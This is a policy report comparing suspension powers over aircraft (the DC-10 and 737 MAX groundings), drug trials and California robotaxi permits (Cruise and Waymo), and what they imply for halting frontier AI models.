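# Suspending deployed AI systems after an incident: what aviation, drug trials and robotaxi permits show about frontier AI

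## What a suspension is and what it acts on

On 6 June 1979 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspended its approval of the design of the DC-10, a McDonnell-Douglas passenger jet. Twelve days earlier, an American Airlines DC-10 had crashed after take-off in Chicago, killing 273 people, and inspectors had since found cracks in the structures that hold the engines on other DC-10s. The emergency order, reprinted in the federal accident investigator's report on the crash (NTSB, 1979), was to run until the head of the FAA found that the DC-10 met the certification rules.

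In this report, a suspension is an official order that temporarily stops an activity the government had permitted. The activity may resume, usually after the maker meets stated conditions. US regulators have long had this power over aircraft and drug trials, and California has it over driverless taxis. The United States had no such power written for AI in June 2026, when it used its export laws to halt two of the most capable AI models.

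"Suspension" also has a disciplinary meaning. According to the FAA's *Enforcement Actions*, the agency suspends a certificate for a fixed number of days to punish a violation and deter others, and suspends one indefinitely when the holder has yet to show that it meets the standards for having it. The indefinite kind is the one that matters after an incident. It lasts until the holder shows that it meets those standards, which may never happen, whereas a fixed suspension ends when the days run out.

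### The alternatives

Revocation is the permanent withdrawal of a permission, and the FAA uses it when it decides that a holder is no longer qualified. In California, revocation looks rather like suspension, because a revoked driverless-vehicle permit can be restored. The *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new rules on deploying driverless vehicles, requires the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to lift a suspension or revocation once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

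A restriction stops part of an activity and lets the rest go on. The California DMV can shrink a company's fleet, cut its hours, limit the areas or weather in which its cars drive, or require a human test driver on board. In November 2026, after driverless cars from the robotaxi company Waymo drove into a freeway construction zone, the DMV barred the company's driverless vehicles from California freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Outside California this was a voluntary pause, though the headline calls it a suspension. The DMV could not have ordered it there, and Waymo can end it without asking the DMV.

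In a recall, a maker keeps its permission while it corrects a defect in products already in use. Software can be corrected without returning the products. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* describes a voluntary recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles in June 2026 that consisted of a software update. The cars stayed off highways until they received it. Waymo filed the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal agency that has no part in issuing California's permits. But an open federal recall of a vehicle's automated driving system is one of the grounds on which the DMV may suspend a permit immediately, and the suspension then covers only the recalled vehicles.

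A fine takes money but lets the activity continue. The FAA can fine a large company up to $1.2 million on its own authority in most aviation cases, and the penalty for a single violation is generally between $1,100 and $75,000. Stopping the activity can cost far more. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* put the airlines' losses during the grounding at about $5 million a day, in 1979 dollars. Even so, under the aviation title of the U.S. Code, the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA orders, may replace a suspension or revocation with a civil penalty.

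Refusing to issue new permits leaves existing permits in force, but it can still limit the companies that hold them. A company with a California permit needs new approval to enter a new area, add a vehicle model or raise its maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The DMV can hold the company to its present scope by turning down these applications.

### What each permission covers

An aircraft type certificate is the official approval of a design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. The FAA grants the certificate to the manufacturer and can suspend it, which stops airlines from flying the aircraft. McDonnell-Douglas held the DC-10's certificate, but when the FAA suspended it in 1979, 138 aircraft at eight US airlines stood idle for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*.

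The FAA had less authority over foreign aircraft. On the day it suspended the certificate, it also issued a special regulation banning foreign-operated DC-10s from US airspace. Foreign airlines challenged the regulation in *British Caledonian Airways Limited*, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FAA had acted illegally. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban*, the court reasoned that the international agreement on such emergencies lets a country close its airspace because of conditions on the ground, but does not let it ban landings and take-offs because it doubts the airworthiness of particular foreign aircraft.

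The FAA can also ground an aircraft type without touching its certificate. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) prohibited flights of the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2025, after an engine and its pylon (the structure that joins engine to wing) separated from an MD-11 in a crash, the agency issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect and repair before further flight. It soon extended the directive to the DC-10 and MD-10, whose engine mountings are similar, as AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reported. The legal test was also different. According to the passage in Airways' *FAA Grounds MD-11, DC-10, MD-10*, it was whether an "unsafe condition" is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. People call all of these groundings, so you can't tell from the word alone whether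 the regulator has suspended a certificate or something else.

Permission for a drug trial rests on an investigational new drug application, or IND, which a sponsor (typically a drug company) files with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a drug on people. The FDA's stop order is called a clinical hold. *IND Application Procedures*, published by the FDA, defines it as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way, so the legal term covers both a kind of refusal and a true suspension. A hold may apply to one study or every study under the application. The director of the FDA division that reviews the drug typically issues the hold, and that official ranks several levels below the agency head who issued the DC-10 order.

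California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to companies. A deployment permit lets a manufacturer run driverless vehicles on public roads outside any testing programme, within the places, speeds and conditions specified in the permit. It stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company surrenders it. Before applying to deploy, a maker of ordinary cars must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Testing and deployment need separate permits, so the DMV can withdraw some and leave others in force, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*,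 2023).

A robotaxi company in California also answers to a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV's new rules left the commission's separate requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Waymo had the DMV's approval when it expanded its driverless service into more of northern and southern California, but it still had to send the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan for review (CPUC, 2026).

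The table gives the wording of the main legal grounds on which each authority may act. The FDA and the DMV have other grounds, some of which concern paperwork or misleading information rather than danger.

| Permission | Authority | Legal words that trigger a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate for an aircraft design | FAA | "safety in air commerce or air transportation and the public interest require that action" |
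| Flights by an aircraft type already certified | FAA | "an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce" |
| Drug trial under an IND | FDA | "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" |
| Permit to deploy driverless vehicles in California | DMV | "imminent hazard" for an immediate stop; "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury" after 30 days' notice |

### Four questions for the regulator

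Anyone deciding whether to order a stop under one of these laws faces the same four questions: how much evidence is enough, what hearing the company gets, how fast to act, and what reinstatement requires.

The evidentiary threshold is the amount of proof a regulator needs before it may act. None of the phrases in the table quantifies it. "Imminent" is mostly about timing, while "unreasonable" lets the official weigh a risk against the activity's benefits. In 1979 the FAA found only that it had reason to believe the DC-10 "may not" meet the requirements for a certificate, which is much easier to show twelve days after a crash than that the aircraft is unsafe.

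Due process is the notice, reasons, hearing and review that the government owes to whoever it stops. In the United States, the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* generally requires an agency to give notice before it starts proceedings to suspend a licence, except in cases of wilful misconduct or when public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A stop after a serious accident will often qualify for the safety exception, so in practice much of the argument is about what process the company gets afterwards.

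Acting quickly makes both of these harder. An official who acts on the first day knows less than one who waits a month, and has had less time to hear the company out. But the danger continues while the official waits, and waiting also draws criticism. Time accused the FAA's administrator of "vacillating for twelve days" before he suspended the DC-10's certificate. The laws therefore provide both a slow procedure and a fast one. The DMV ordinarily gives 30 days' written notice but can skip it for an imminent hazard, and the FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone.

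Reinstatement is the decision to let the activity resume, together with the conditions for resuming. McDonnell-Douglas knew which standard it had to meet because the FAA's order referred to the existing airworthiness rules for large aircraft. Under California's looser rules, a suspended company describes how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV decides whether it is satisfied. This leaves room for judgement on a new technology but makes it harder for the company to know when it has done enough.

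### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer uses to turn a request into text, code or some action on another computer. Chatbots and coding assistants are products that companies build around a model, and thousands of products may use the same model. A model can stop being a frontier model within a year or so, without changing, because better ones have appeared.

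Most people use these models as a hosted service. The developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. They do this through an app or through a programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. The developer can close one account, block a country or switch the model off for everybody. It can also replace the model with a different version overnight, and users may not notice.

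Developers also offer models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power. A bank that uses a model this way may deal only with the cloud company. A regulator who wants to stop the model therefore needs to know whether the developer can withdraw it without the cloud company's help, or whether the order must name the cloud company too.

A suspension can't fully stop an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download and run on their own machines. An order can make the developer take the file down and forbid it to publish the next version, but copies already downloaded keep working. Unlike the FAA, which could count the DC-10s, the developer has no list of who has those copies.

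Most of these services have no licence to suspend. The U.S. Code (2020) counts any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission" as a licence. Even under that broad definition, a company can normally offer a chatbot or a programming interface without a licence for the model. The exceptions are mostly AI systems inside products that already need approval, such as the software that drives a robotaxi.

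A legislature could in principle give some agency the power to stop an AI service even if the service has no licence to suspend. The FAA used a similar emergency power to prohibit flights of the 737 MAX. But a permit gives a regulator things that a bare prohibition does not. To get one, a company has to hand over evidence about its product and meet some standard before anything has gone wrong. After an incident, the regulator can go back to that evidence, and when the company asks to return, both sides can measure the product against the standard.

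## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough: grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the type three days later. For most of the time between the crashes, the FAA knew which software had probably caused the first one, and its engineers had estimated how many more crashes to expect. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

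### A warning to pilots

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added it to change how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the oncoming air at a steep angle. The aircraft has a sensor on each side to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one. In a summary of its later review, the FAA (2020) explained how a single bad sensor could bring down the aircraft. A false high reading made MCAS tilt the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch, but five seconds after they released it, MCAS tilted the stabilizer again. These movements added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the other tail controls.

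Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It required crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer started moving by itself. The directive left the software unchanged, but the FAA called it an interim measure and also told Boeing to change the software. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks.

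Until then, safety depended on pilots reacting correctly to a system that Boeing had left out of their manual. There was already evidence that they might not. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the same failure in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in 2020 after an 18-month investigation, found no evidence that Boeing had given the FAA this test result.

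### The estimate of 15 crashes

In early December 2018, FAA engineers calculated what would happen if nobody fixed MCAS. They used a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives its basic formula:

Fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence ends badly × severity

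An occurrence here is a failed sensor setting off MCAS. The expected number of occurrences depends on how often sensors fail and how much the fleet will fly over its remaining life. The chance that an occurrence leads to a crash depends mostly on the pilots, and the engineers assumed that one in 100 would fail to react properly. For severity, they assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

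The engineers estimated that, with the emergency directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its life, which they put at 30 years for an eventual 4,800 aircraft. The House Transportation Committee calculated that this meant one fatal crash every two years.

The near-term risk looked much smaller than the 30-year estimate, which sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Only a few hundred MAXs were flying in December 2018, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the risk were the same for every aircraft in every year, the chance of another MCAS crash before July would be 2% or 3%. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA declined to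 discuss the estimate with the National Academies' panel, so whether officials reasoned this way is unknown.

The calculation was weak because the share of pilots who would fail to react properly was a guess, and the formula multiplies everything else by it. If that share were one in ten, the same method would give 150 crashes over the fleet's life and roughly a one in four chance of a crash before July. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA has no quantified data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, as HSToday reported.

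A small fleet also makes a dangerous aircraft look safer than it is. Someone boarding a MAX in December 2018 faced the same risk on that flight whether 300 or 4,800 were in service. TARAM therefore also measures individual risk, the rate of fatal injury per flight hour. Engineers use it when a fleet flies so little that the expected number of accidents is acceptable but the danger to each passenger isn't.

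Only the FAA's administrator can decide to ground an aircraft, and the agency gives its engineers no numerical threshold for recommending it. The National Academies supported leaving a threshold out of TARAM, since an administrator should consider other things too, but they called it critical that senior officials see and understand the results. It's unclear whether that happened in 2018. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he didn't know the details of the estimate, and the FAA refused to tell the committee which of its leaders had known about it.

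The FAA also gave conflicting accounts of how much it had understood. Steve Dickson, who became administrator after the grounding, testified in December 2019 that the agency "really didn't know" the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. He later wrote to the committee that after the accident the FAA knew that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. When Bahrami was asked whether he had decided that the changes could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did," and explained that cockpit design relies on pilots to do certain things.

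Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs in the five months between the two crashes, which brought the world fleet to 387.

### From 10 to 13 March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on a Sunday morning, killing all 157 people on board. The December estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another MCAS crash by that date, so either the second crash had another cause or the estimate was badly wrong. Nobody could yet tell which, but the coincidence was itself evidence, and every regulator in the world had it on the first day.

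By 12 March authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* also lists the European Union among those that grounded it within 48 hours of the crash. This was unusual, because countries usually follow the lead of the state of design, the country whose authority approved the aircraft's design. For the MAX, this was the United States. The state of design has the main responsibility for the safety of the design in service, receives the manufacturer's data and passes safety information to other countries.

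The FAA's own practice allows exceptions. Its draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* includes guidance for cases where the agency is considering unilateral action on a foreign-made aircraft. Other countries took unilateral action on an American-made aircraft when they grounded the 737 MAX.

The FAA was still refusing to ground the aircraft on the evening of 12 March, when its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, announced that a review of the available data "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify action (FAA, 2021). The foreign regulators had no better data than the FAA, and probably had less, but they were willing to stop the aircraft until somebody showed that the crashes were unrelated, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a connection first.

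American airline workers were also divided. The flight attendants' unions wanted the aircraft grounded, while the Southwest pilots' union shared its airline's confidence in it. A representative of United's pilots pointed out that they had flown 23,000 hours in the MAX 9 without any sign of trouble. Those hours were weak evidence that the aircraft was safe. If a jet flies about 3,000 hours a year, the December estimate implies one crash in almost 29 million hours, and even an aircraft 100 times as dangerous would probably fly 23,000 hours without crashing.

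Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office that oversees Boeing recommended grounding the MAX because the two crashes looked similar to them, the inspector general found in 2023. Greg Wallace reported the findings for CNN in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*. One engineer drafted an analysis on 12 March that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An FAA official noted at the time that this suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. The engineer never finished the analysis and managers never reviewed it, because they lacked detailed flight data.

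AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* disputes that headquarters overrode anyone, and stresses the inspector general's explanation for the delay. The FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but the raw data weren't specific enough to compare with the Lion Air flight. Officials were also receiving information about the aircraft's configuration, some of which suggested that MCAS might not have been involved. These accounts are largely compatible, because the engineers recommended grounding and managers chose to wait for data that might have proved the engineers wrong. The inspector general concluded that waiting was consistent with the agency's normal process, but that the process was outdated.

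The missing evidence arrived on the morning of 13 March, after analysts had worked through the night on refined satellite tracking data. In an urgent call, Boeing showed Bahrami that the paths of the two flights matched when laid over each other. Investigators at the crash site had also found a flap actuator in the retracted position. MCAS works only when the flaps, which are panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing, are retracted. Bahrami told committee staff that he went straight to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA announced the decision at 3 p.m. President Trump had publicly called for a grounding the same day, so the evidence wasn't the only pressure on the agency, but Bahrami's account gives a specific reason for acting then and not the day before.

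### What the law required

The November 2018 directive and the March 2019 order had to meet different legal tests. To issue the directive, the FAA had to find an unsafe condition, as it later did for the MD-11 directive. It made that finding about every 737 MAX nine days after the first crash. The FAA then had to require some correction, but it could still decide whether a new procedure for pilots was enough.

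To issue the order, the FAA's acting administrator had to find that a safety emergency required immediate action. The FAA cited only "some similarities" between the accidents that called for further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause". It didn't find that MCAS had caused the second crash, or that the design was defective.

If a possible shared cause was enough on 13 March, the law probably would have allowed an order on 11 March too. The statute doesn't mention flight data. The FAA was applying its own standard, which came from seeing itself as an agency that acts on data. There are good reasons for that standard, since a regulator that grounds aircraft only because two crashes look similar will ground some safe ones. But the FAA's "no basis" meant that it lacked the kind of evidence it preferred, and the public could easily have thought it meant there was no evidence of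 danger.

The order barred airlines from operating the aircraft. In 1979 the FAA had taken the stronger legal step of suspending the DC-10's type certificate. Boeing kept its approval for the MAX and continued to build it, and by February 2020 the company had an estimated 400 undelivered aircraft. A MAX already in the air when the order took effect could continue to its next planned landing. The FAA could also permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, including the test flights Boeing would need to prove a fix.

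The order also covered foreign airlines flying in US territory. A court had ruled a similar ban on foreign DC-10s illegal, but including foreign airlines made little practical difference this time because almost every other country had already grounded the 737 MAX. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The FAA gave no technical conditions for lifting the grounding, because it was acting on suspicion and on 13 March nobody knew exactly what Boeing would have to fix. The prohibition would end when the administrator decided it was no longer needed to deal with the emergency.

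### Twenty months to return

Boeing first proposed changing how MCAS switches on and resets. As testing went on, the FAA widened its review to the larger flight control system that includes MCAS and eventually identified seven safety issues.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could set off MCAS | The software uses both sensors |
| MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly | It pushes once each time the angle becomes too high |
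| Repeated pushes could overpower the pilots | A limit always leaves the pilots enough control |
| Crews couldn't manage the failure effectively | Boeing revised eight procedures for abnormal situations and proposed new training |
| A warning that the sensors disagree worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |
| A very rare computer fault could move the stabilizer and require a quick response | The computers check each other and shut down wrong commands |
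| A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air jet | The repair manual adds an independent check, and airlines test both sensors before an aircraft returns |

Reviewers found the sixth problem during the safety review that followed the crashes. Fixing it required a new software design that used both flight control computers at once, and testing how that design handled failures lasted until August 2020. Reviewers also found wiring bundles too close together in about 12 places, which broke existing rules and could in rare cases have led to a loss of control. Boeing asked to leave the wiring as it was, but the FAA refused. A grounding gives a regulator time and a reason to examine the whole product, so repairs can extend well beyond the defect that prompted the grounding.

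The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) sets out the remaining steps. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests in December 2019. In June 2020 and again in September, FAA staff audited how Boeing had developed the software, to verify that the code implemented the safety requirements. FAA and Boeing pilots flew the certification tests over three days at the end of June. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union then tested the proposed training on pilots with different levels of experience, and the public had 45 days to comment on the design changes. Dickson took the training himself and flew the aircraft for two hours.

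The FAA normally delegates some of its compliance checks to Boeing employees. For the MCAS changes, it did all the checks itself, and its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the review by August 2020. Even so, the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. These tests mattered because the assumption about pilots' reaction speed had proved wrong in 2018. The final design depended much less on pilots reacting in time, so a biased test could do less damage.

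Dickson lifted the order on 18 November 2020, a day after approving the design. Before their aircraft could fly again, airlines had to install the new software, separate the wiring, do the maintenance that parked aircraft need and get FAA approval for their training programmes. FAA staff also inspected each newly built MAX in person.

Elwell told foreign regulators in May 2019 that each country would have to decide for itself whether to let the 737 MAX fly again, and the FAA repeated this near the end of its review. The agency shared its data and invited nine foreign authorities to help examine how it had certified the flight controls. Other regulators had grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without waiting for the agency, so they had little reason to accept the FAA's assurance that it was safe. Boeing therefore had to satisfy several authorities, and the FAA's approval covered only US airlines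 and US-registered aircraft.

### Faster decisions about other aircraft

The FAA moved much faster in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon, causing no serious injuries. Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, said the agency grounded the model within hours. Union College's *Boeing 737 MAX Government Investigation* dates the blowout to 5 January and the FAA's approval of an inspection procedure to 24 January. The FAA announced that each of the 171 grounded aircraft could return to service once it passed inspection. At the same time, the agency refused to let Boeing increase MAX production.

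The case for grounding was clearer than it had been on 12 March 2019, even though nobody had died. Officials could see what had failed from the hole in the side of the aircraft, without tracking data. Somebody had installed the plug improperly, and inspectors could look for the same fault on other aircraft, so the FAA could set precise terms for return within three weeks. After the 2018 crash, the suspected cause was software that was identical on every MAX, so inspecting individual aircraft couldn't have separated safe ones from dangerous ones.

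In 2013 the FAA grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after batteries overheated on two of the planes. Its airworthiness directive required airlines to demonstrate that the batteries were safe. This put the burden of proof on the companies, as the foreign bans on the MAX did six years later. More than three months passed before the FAA approved changes to the batteries and the 787 could fly again.

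The MD-11 grounding in 2025 also began with visible physical evidence. The FAA then extended it to the DC-10 and MD-10 because of their resemblance to the MD-11. It hadn't been willing to act on resemblance in the first days after the Ethiopian crash, although it is easier to establish that two aircraft share a structure than that two crashes share a cause.

### A break-even rule

None of these decisions came from a formula, but a simple one helps to show what is at stake in waiting. Suppose that stopping a product costs C dollars a day. If the suspected defect is real, leaving the product in use causes an average of H dollars of harm a day. The regulator thinks there is a probability p that the defect is real. Continuing then causes an expected harm of p × H a day, and stopping is cheaper whenever

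p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

If stopping a product costs $2 million a day and leaving an unsafe one in use causes $40 million of harm a day, the break-even probability that the product is unsafe is 2/40, or 5%. The regulator should therefore stop the product even if it is almost 95% likely to be safe. If the harm were only $4 million a day, the regulator would need to be at least 50% sure that the product was unsafe. A regulator can't decide whether the evidence is strong enough without estimating how bad the harm would be and how much a stop would cost.

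Under this rule, the break-even probability is roughly the same for a country with ten MAXs as for the US, whose airlines had 74, because a smaller fleet reduces C and H in about the same proportion. If all the regulators were following the rule with the same evidence, they should have acted at about the same time. The FAA may have had reasons to think a connection less likely, including the conflicting reports about the aircraft's configuration. Unlike the foreign regulators, it would also have been admitting, by grounding the MAX, that its own approval of the design might have been a mistake. That admission doesn't belong in C, but it could easily be counted there.

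The FAA's risk formulas contain no term for the cost of grounding, and its engineers compare the danger with fixed guidelines. The MAX shows why an agency might prefer this to weighing expected harm against cost. If the 25% chance of a crash in 60 days applied to the world fleet, a crash would kill 157 people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is about $6.5 million a day. By Time's figure, the DC-10 grounding cost airlines around $36,000 per aircraft per day in 1979 dollars. At that rate, grounding 387 MAXs would cost $14 million a day, so a rule that weighed harm against cost would have kept them flying.

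Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, and the inputs are part of the problem. Airlines' losses overstate the cost to society, because many passengers fly on another aircraft and another airline gets their money. The figure for harm also leaves out the damage that a third MAX crash, after two warnings, would have done to public trust in flying. There is also a moral objection. Passengers who don't know they are boarding an aircraft with 13 times the accepted risk have a complaint even if the totals favour flying. Unlike a comparison of totals, a fixed limit on risk protects them.

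Another problem with the rule is that it treats each day separately, which works if the regulator can stop the product today and restart it tomorrow without extra difficulty. But a grounding leaves aircraft and crews in the wrong places and forces passengers to rebook, and once officials have publicly doubted a design, they need a good reason to approve it again. It can therefore be sensible to wait briefly before grounding if decisive evidence is due. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA was waiting for an analysis that finished within hours, so that delay was much easier to defend than the decision to keep flying for seven months on an untested assumption about pilots.

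Finally, p is an estimate and may be a poor one. The National Academies advised the FAA to calculate an uncertainty range for its risk figures, and warned that a range spanning the guideline doesn't support a clear decision. The risk figure in the 12 March draft could have been ten times too high and still justified action under the guideline. The draft's main weakness was that it assumed the two crashes were related, and they might not have been.

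The rule also offers only two choices, to stop everything or to carry on. The emergency directive of November 2018 was an attempt at something in between, and it failed because it depended on pilots responding as the engineers had assumed. A partial measure can work better when the regulator can identify the dangerous uses and prevent them.

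## Choosing how much to stop: robotaxi permits in California

California's DMV has ordered both a whole-fleet stop and a partial one. In October 2023 it took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads, three weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026 it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on other roads.

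Both companies held the same kinds of permit, and the DMV set no end date in either case. But the DMV could say where the danger was only in Waymo's case, and it also had reason to doubt what Cruise had told it.

### Who can stop a robotaxi

A company needs both a DMV deployment permit and approval from the CPUC, the state's utilities commission, to charge for driverless rides. The CPUC requires the DMV permit before it grants approval, so a DMV suspension also undercuts the CPUC's approval.

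The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) looks mainly at how a company treats its passengers. A company must explain, for example, how riders will find the right car, how they can reach staff during the trip, and what happens if someone outside the car threatens them. The CPUC kept to this role in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had protested Waymo's expansion because stalled cars might block buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. CPUC staff rejected the protest. They considered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, and said the DMV was responsible for whether the cars could drive safely.

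The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which handles recalls, can investigate a robotaxi company anywhere in the country.

When the DMV suspended Cruise, state rules normally required 15 days' written notice before it could suspend a testing permit. The exception, in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*, was that the DMV "shall immediately suspend or revoke" the permit if the company's conduct made this necessary for the safety of people on the road. The word "shall" required officials to act once they reached that conclusion. The "imminent hazard" exception in today's deployment rules is similar.

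The DMV could also act against a company for misrepresenting safety information, which was a separate ground from the danger of the cars. It used both grounds against Cruise.

### Cruise

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard and stopped. The car then began to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

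Cruise's representatives met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that the video ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise didn't mention any further movement. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

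The missing seconds change how well the car appears to have performed. In the shorter version, it brakes hard when a person hit by another driver lands in front of it, which is arguably the best it could have done. The longer version shows that the car either failed to detect the person underneath it or detected them and didn't respond properly.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. The car in the accident had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might behave the same way. It found that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused some. It also found that Cruise's omission had made it harder to evaluate the cars quickly. Cruise could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime.

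In its safety finding, the DMV said only that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. One accident couldn't show how often the cars would fail in this way, and a Cruise spokesperson told KQED that it was an "extremely rare event". Rarity was a weaker defence than it would have been for a human driver because, unlike human drivers, cars with the same software can all be expected to make the same mistake in the same situation.

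The DMV had the full video for 11 days before it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. If the cars were dangerous enough then to require an immediate suspension, they were probably just as dangerous on 14 October. Officials may have used the time to check what had happened, since they could no longer rely on Cruise's account. An incomplete account can therefore delay a suspension twice, first by hiding the danger and then by giving officials more to verify.

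The CPUC quickly suspended Cruise's permission to carry the public, paying or not. It had approved Cruise and Waymo's expansion in San Francisco only that August, and the city attorney had already asked it to reconsider. Peter Finn, a vice president of the Teamsters union, which had campaigned against driverless vehicles, called the DMV's decision "too little too late". He argued regulators should have made sure the cars were safe before the public rode in them.

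By then, both state agencies and NHTSA were investigating Cruise. NHTSA had written in a memo on 16 October that Cruise might not have exercised appropriate caution around pedestrians.

The DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to get its permits back, but Cruise did not regain them. A California State Assembly paper with mileage figures up to November 2025 lists Cruise as having lost both permits and Waymo as the only autonomous-vehicle company with a deployment permit. A suspension with no end date can become permanent in practice without the regulator having to justify a revocation.

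Even under this suspension, Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, who could have kept the car still after the first impact. The company could continue working on the problem without exposing the public to a driverless car.

The DMV would have struggled to write a sensible narrower order. Pedestrians are everywhere in San Francisco, and the car did its damage at 7 miles per hour, so neither a smaller area nor a lower speed limit would have removed the danger. Cruise could perhaps have disabled the pullover manoeuvre after any collision with a person. But the DMV would have had to rely on Cruise to explain the fault and confirm the change, three weeks after Cruise had left the most important part out of its account of the accident.

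### Smaller stops and outside evidence

The DMV's power to restrict part of a company's operations, such as its fleet size or locations, comes from rules it announced in April 2026. The regulation it had used to suspend Cruise's testing permit mentioned only suspension and revocation.

Local emergency officials can now also send robotaxi companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, for instance during a fire. Each company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV may restrict or suspend a company that ignores the order.

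California can therefore stop driverless cars on several scales:

| What stops | What can continue | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in an emergency area | Driving everywhere else | Local emergency officials |
| Driverless operation on freeways | Rides on other roads, and freeway tests with a human at the wheel | DMV |
| Vehicles under an open federal recall | Vehicles outside the recall | DMV |
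| Carrying passengers | Driving without passengers, if the DMV allows it | CPUC |
| All driverless operation | Testing with a safety driver | DMV |

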